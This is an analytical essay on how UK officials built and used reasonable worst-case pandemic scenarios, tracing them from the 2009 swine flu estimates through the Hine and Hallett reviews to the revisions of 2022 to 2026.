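The July figure is roughly 19 million patients multiplied by a fatality ratio of 0.35%. In September, officials cut the ratio to 0.1% but kept the number of patients the same, and in October they cut the number of patients too. About 320 people died after 29 October, a third of the deaths in the last worst case.

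Hine says the modellers struggled because many infections were too mild for doctors to notice and many people already had some immunity to similar viruses. Nobody therefore knew how many people had caught the virus, which made it hard to estimate how deadly it was or how far it would spread. *Mortality from pandemic A/H1N1 2009 influenza* (Donaldson, Rutter and Ellis, 2009) estimated 26 deaths per 100,000 cases in England up to 8 November, with a range of 11 to 66. The central estimate is about a thirteenth of the July limit. If the same ratio held across Britain for the whole pandemic, 457 deaths would mean about 1.8 million patients, a tenth of the 19 million in the scenario. Other estimates of the number of patients run from 800,000 (Williams, 2010, in the magazine Public Finance) to the 3 to 6 million implied by the modelling group's later figures. By all these estimates, the July scenario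 had too many patients and too high a fatality ratio.

A worst case should turn out too high nearly every time, so the gap alone does not make the mid-July scenario of 65,000 deaths a bad one. It was close to a repeat of the 1968 pandemic, and it was cautious but defensible at the time. Ministers had heard in early May that British cases looked milder than those of 1968, but also that the virus could mutate, and winter was still to come. Officials lowered the figure as evidence arrived.

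The overestimate cost less than it might seem. Williams reports that the response cost £1.2 billion, of which about £655 million went on vaccine deals and stockpiles in anticipation of a pandemic. Ministers signed contracts for 132 million doses of vaccine on 26 June, three weeks before they published the 65,000 figure. One manufacturer had agreed to a break clause. The other had refused, and the government later had to negotiate to take fewer than 35 million of the 90 million doses it had ordered from that company. Hine judged the response "proportionate and effective" but recommended contracts that let the government change the quantity ordered. This suggests that a high worst-case estimate does less damage when planners can cancel purchases based on it.

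Local services also found the figure somewhat useful. In May, planning for 55,000 deaths was progressing, but regions had gaps in their plans for 210,000 or more. By August, every region had a plan for 65,000. Hine declined to say what the right worst case would be, but she thought it unsatisfactory for a national plan to imply that services could cope with many thousands more deaths than they were equipped to handle.

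### A worst case taken for a prediction

England's Chief Medical Officer was careful to tell journalists that 65,000 deaths was a figure to plan against, and some reported it that way, but the public still thought the government was "predicting" that number.

Hine found that the term "reasonable worst-case scenario" was part of the problem because it suggests a reasonably likely event. The scenario combined a pessimistic value for each quantity, and some of her interviewees objected that such a combination was extremely unlikely. She recommended that the health departments reconsider the term and that a working group review how officials calculate and publish these scenarios.

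The lack of a published forecast may have mattered more than the wording. Once the first wave had provided enough data, the modellers produced forecasts of the second wave that Hine calls very accurate. The government never used them publicly because it was still focused on the planning assumptions, so people had only the upper limit as a guide to what would probably happen. Hine recommended releasing forecasts regularly so that no single number would be big news. She also wanted ministers to decide early in a pandemic whether to provide for the worst case or to act on the most likely outcome while watching for changes.

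Officials kept using the term, although they acknowledged in a later influenza planning document, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), that people had misunderstood the word "reasonable". They also kept combining pessimistic values. In the 2014 risk assessment, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), they wrote that combining the figures "can be misleading" and that high rates of both illness and death were relatively unlikely, but they still advised planning for 750,000 deaths.

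### The assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019

The Cabinet Office kept two classified assessments of the dangers facing the country, one for domestic emergencies and one for national security, until it merged them in 2019. Officials described each risk with one reasonable worst-case scenario. They had two such scenarios for human disease, an influenza pandemic and an "emerging infectious disease". Hallett's report gives the figures.

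| Year | Influenza pandemic: people ill | Deaths | Emerging disease: people ill | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Half the population | 750,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 30 million | 750,000 | 2,000–10,000 | 101–1,000 |
| 2019 | 32.8 million | 820,000 | 2,000 | 200 |

The influenza scenario hardly changed between 2016 and 2019. In both versions, 2.5% of the people who fall ill die, so the extra 70,000 deaths in 2019 come only from a larger population. Neither the mild pandemic of 2009 nor Hine's review had altered the figures.

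COVID-19 had killed 75,346 people in Britain by the end of 2020, despite lockdowns. That is nearly 380 times the 200 deaths in the emerging disease scenario and about a tenth of the 820,000 in the influenza scenario. The influenza scenario was therefore large enough, but it described a disease for which Britain had stockpiled antiviral drugs and had a vaccine industry ready to begin production.

In February 2013, the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, which advised the Department of Health, called an outbreak of a new respiratory disease "likely" and "probable" but said it could not yet estimate the likelihood or impact beyond that. The department nevertheless based the figures in the small scenario on the 2002–03 SARS outbreak alone. The scenario's ratio of one death for every ten people ill is close to the SARS fatality ratio of 9.6%. Hallett called the use of a single model a significant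 error, because it implied to everyone who relied on the assessment that a new disease other than influenza would not spread well enough to cause a pandemic.

SARS infected about 8,000 people worldwide before health services contained it. In its 2016 assessment, the Cabinet Office wrote that the worst likely result of such an outbreak was cases among returning travellers, their families and close contacts, and hospital staff. It thought a wider threat through "sustained spread" unlikely. It noted that a new disease might also spread through food, blood or insects, but gave no separate figures for these routes.

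The same officials recorded high confidence in the influenza assessment and low confidence in the one for emerging diseases. Low confidence should have been a reason to write a second emerging-disease scenario with a larger outbreak. Instead, the assessment included only a small outbreak of a new disease, and its only pandemic scenario was influenza.

Hallett attributes the gap to officials' assumption that the influenza scenario would represent every pandemic well enough. The exclusion rule probably does not explain it. In 2014 and 2016, officials left out risks with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring in five years, but two dangerous coronaviruses had appeared since 2002, so a pandemic caused by a third could hardly have been that unlikely.

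In 2019, officials assumed that basic contact tracing would control the emerging disease, while in the influenza scenario they counted on no measures at all. Neither scenario therefore gave anyone a reason to work out how many tests and contact tracers the country would need for 50,000 cases, a middle stage that Exercises Cygnus and Alice had not covered either.

Britain had already struggled to sustain contact tracing during the swine flu pandemic. In June 2009, when it had about 1,000 confirmed cases, ministers scaled back testing and tracing because the work took too many staff. The later scenario expected tracers to control twice as many cases. The comparison is rough, because ministers had less reason to persist with a mild virus and staff were also giving antiviral drugs to patients' contacts.

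Between 2008 and 2019, officials repeatedly wrote in the assessments that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. When Hallett asked for it, she received only interim plans that two public health agencies had written for SARS in 2003 and MERS in 2014. She was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

### Five flaws

Hallett identified five flaws in how the UK assessed risk, and found that Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had the same flaws because they copied the method. Officials in Scotland mostly replaced the UK population figures with Scottish ones.

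1. Officials relied on one pandemic scenario, influenza, and gave too much weight to how likely it was.
2. They planned to deal with the effects of the disease and did not plan to stop it spreading.
3. They assessed emergencies one at a time, although a pandemic and the response to it can set off others. The assessments included no full analysis of lockdowns, which partly caused a 25% fall in national output between February and April 2020. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser, Patrick Vallance, had warned about connected risks in July 2019.
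4. They neglected slow-building weaknesses, such as poor health, and the people most exposed to them. Official guidance listed people with mobility or mental health problems, children and pregnant women as vulnerable, and made no mention of poverty.
5. They did not connect the assessment to what the country could do. Hallett wanted officials to work out what capabilities each risk calls for, then recalculate the risk given the capabilities the country has. A country able to test and trace on a large scale faces a smaller pandemic risk than one that cannot.

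The first two did the most direct damage in 2020 because they left Britain with so little ready to contain a new virus. The other three would have mattered even in an influenza pandemic.

### The effect of assuming that nothing works

In all three assessments, officials wrote that the influenza scenario left out the effect of any response, because that effect would depend on the nature of the virus. In 2016, they stated that they assumed countermeasures would not be effective.

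An unmitigated worst-case scenario gives an upper limit for beds and mortuary places, but it is a poor guide to what to buy. Suppose the ministry planning for harbour fever can afford either more mortuary places or more contact tracers. In the scenario, 40,000 people die and every mortuary place is useful, but the tracers prevent no infections because the scenario assumes that nothing reduces the spread. A ministry that judged spending by this scenario would therefore always choose the mortuary places.

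Matt Hancock, the health secretary, told the inquiry that this was a failure of "doctrine", and his predecessor Jeremy Hunt agreed. Chris Whitty, England's Chief Medical Officer from 2019, "half" agreed. He thought that officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, but that it was also sensible to have a plan for when all else fails. His position seems right. An unmitigated scenario does harm when it is the only one, and a second scenario that included a response would have shown the value of contact tracers.

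Officials had heard this criticism for years. Mark Walport, then Government Chief Scientific Adviser, wrote to the prime minister in October 2013 that departments used the assessment fairly well for handling emergencies but only "variably" for preventing them. He raised the problem twice more in 2014 and told the inquiry that he was "beginning to sound like a broken record". In 2017, the board that oversaw the next assessment said that supporting decisions about prevention was admirable, but it did not want this to make the document less agile.

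### The officials' defence

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergencies secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that nobody could plan for everything. Her secretariat used scenarios to identify capabilities that it could adapt quickly, and it "did not realistically have the capacity" to write several scenarios for each pandemic. Adding scenarios does take a lot of work if each one needs its own plan and exercises. But one more scenario would have filled the gap that mattered in 2020, and small groups of scientists have written usable sets within two months.

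Officials could also point out that experts throughout the Western world ranked influenza as the greatest danger. Hallett accepted this and said it was still true. She thought it rational to include an influenza pandemic and a SARS-sized outbreak, but not to exclude everything else. Several of the inquiry's scientific witnesses thought officials had paid too much attention to likelihood. Oliver Letwin, a former minister responsible for resilience, argued that an event with a huge impact deserves planning even if it may not happen for many years.

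Some witnesses and departments called COVID-19 a "black swan", Nassim Taleb's term for a catastrophe outside all reasonable expectation. Hallett rejected this because SARS and MERS had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. Letwin was more sympathetic to the general idea because he thought surprises would occur however well governments scan for them. They can both be right, since officials could not have foreseen this virus or its timing, but could have written "a coronavirus that spreads like influenza" into an assessment that already contained both diseases.

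That addition looks easier in hindsight than it was. Someone writing in 2016 could also have proposed a pandemic of a new enterovirus or of something like Ebola, and if either had happened, its omission would have seemed just as obvious to a later inquiry. This is another argument for choosing scenarios by route of spread.

It is also unclear how much a better scenario would have changed. Exercise Alice had already led officials to ask for a quarantine plan, which they never completed. A third entry in a classified assessment might have prompted another unfinished plan.

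South Korea, which responded quickly to COVID-19 after its experience of MERS, offers a partial comparison. Its record suggests that preparing for one coronavirus can help against another that behaves differently. It does not show that a written scenario would have been enough, because a real outbreak may persuade ministers more effectively than a document can. Countries also differ in their laws and in how willing people are to accept quarantine, and people choose South Korea for this comparison partly because it did well.

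### What changed after 2020

In January 2021, the Cabinet Office's emergencies secretariat asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to carry out the first outside review of the national assessment. The academy delivered its report in September 2021. According to Hallett, it recommended developing a range of scenarios for each risk, studying how risks connect, and basing decisions more on impact and preparedness than on likelihood.

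Officials rewrote the pandemic entry in 2022. The new text, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, describes a generic pandemic "rather than focussing on a single disease", but it keeps the percentages and the assumption that no measure reduces the spread. It does list capabilities that the earlier scenarios gave no reason to build, including contact tracing that can expand with the outbreak.

Officials also revised the scenario for a small outbreak. In the 2022 version, a new respiratory virus arrives with up to 10 travellers, and contact tracing and isolation end the outbreak within two to six months. Officials now state that if containment failed, the outbreak would become a large epidemic or a pandemic. This connects the small-outbreak and pandemic scenarios, but there is still no scenario for an outbreak of between 2,000 and 33.5 million cases.

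The same chapter has four scenarios for animal diseases, because officials wanted to show that different animal pathogens call for different planning. That reasoning applies equally to human diseases, but the chapter has only one scenario for a human pandemic, with a list of variations that gives no figures.

Hallett's report in July 2024 made a six-part recommendation on risk assessment, the first part of which was to move away from single worst-case scenarios towards a wider range (UK Covid-19 Inquiry). All four UK governments replied in January 2025. In an update that July, the UK government (2025) promised to start reviewing its method by the end of the year, to see how variations and extra scenarios could feature more prominently. It had also begun work with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a pilot in which assessors would consider a broader range of scenarios alongside the country's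 capacity to respond. Groups of outside experts, including one on vulnerable people, now challenge the assumptions behind the assessment.

In March 2026, DHSC based its strategy on five routes of transmission but took its figures from the single respiratory worst-case scenario of 840,000 deaths. In June, UKHSA published separate influenza and coronavirus pandemic scenarios. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* and a guide to it followed in July.

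The table sets these documents, and the 2025 update, against Hallett's recommendation.

| Hallett asked for | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A range of scenarios for each risk | One pandemic scenario in the Register, and a second from UKHSA for a coronavirus | Figures for a pandemic that is not respiratory |
| Prevention and mitigation | Control measures and a vaccine in UKHSA's coronavirus scenario | Any successful response in the 840,000-death scenario |
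| Combined effects of several risks | A combined winter scenario from UKHSA, and a Cabinet Office tool that maps connections | A pandemic combined with another emergency |
| Long-term risks | A published list of 26, which assessors must consider for each sudden emergency | Slow-building epidemics in UKHSA's assessment |
| Effects on vulnerable people | UKHSA scores for groups such as prisoners and people in social care, for some risks | Separate scores for children |
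| The country's own capacity | The pilot with the Royal Academy of Engineering | Advice from UKHSA on managing the risks it scores |

The government has only partly met the first request. Its scenarios now cover a repeat of COVID-19, which the 2019 scenarios did not, but they are still weakest for diseases that Britain has not recently faced. The UK government's guide lists flooding from rivers, the sea and heavy rain as three separate risks, but has only one entry for pandemics.

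One obstacle to using a range of scenarios may be that officials see different scenarios for the same risk as a problem. Where a risk appears in both documents, UKHSA uses the Register's scenario to avoid "conflicting scenarios". This helps a hospital manager who needs one number, but planning for a range requires scenarios that differ. Officials could keep one scenario as the common standard and publish the others to test whether plans work outside it.

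Neither the Register nor UKHSA's assessment also includes a mild pandemic, although the most recent influenza pandemic was mild. Hine asked the government's vaccine advisers in 2010 to prepare strategies for both severe and milder pandemics, and Hallett wanted scenarios "up to and beyond" the reasonable worst case. A mild scenario would let ministers practise deciding when to scale back a response, as they had to do in 2009.

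The gap is more serious for severe diseases that spread in other ways. The DHSC staff writing plans for them have no published figures for cases or hospital patients in a pandemic spread by touch, contaminated food, blood or mosquitoes.
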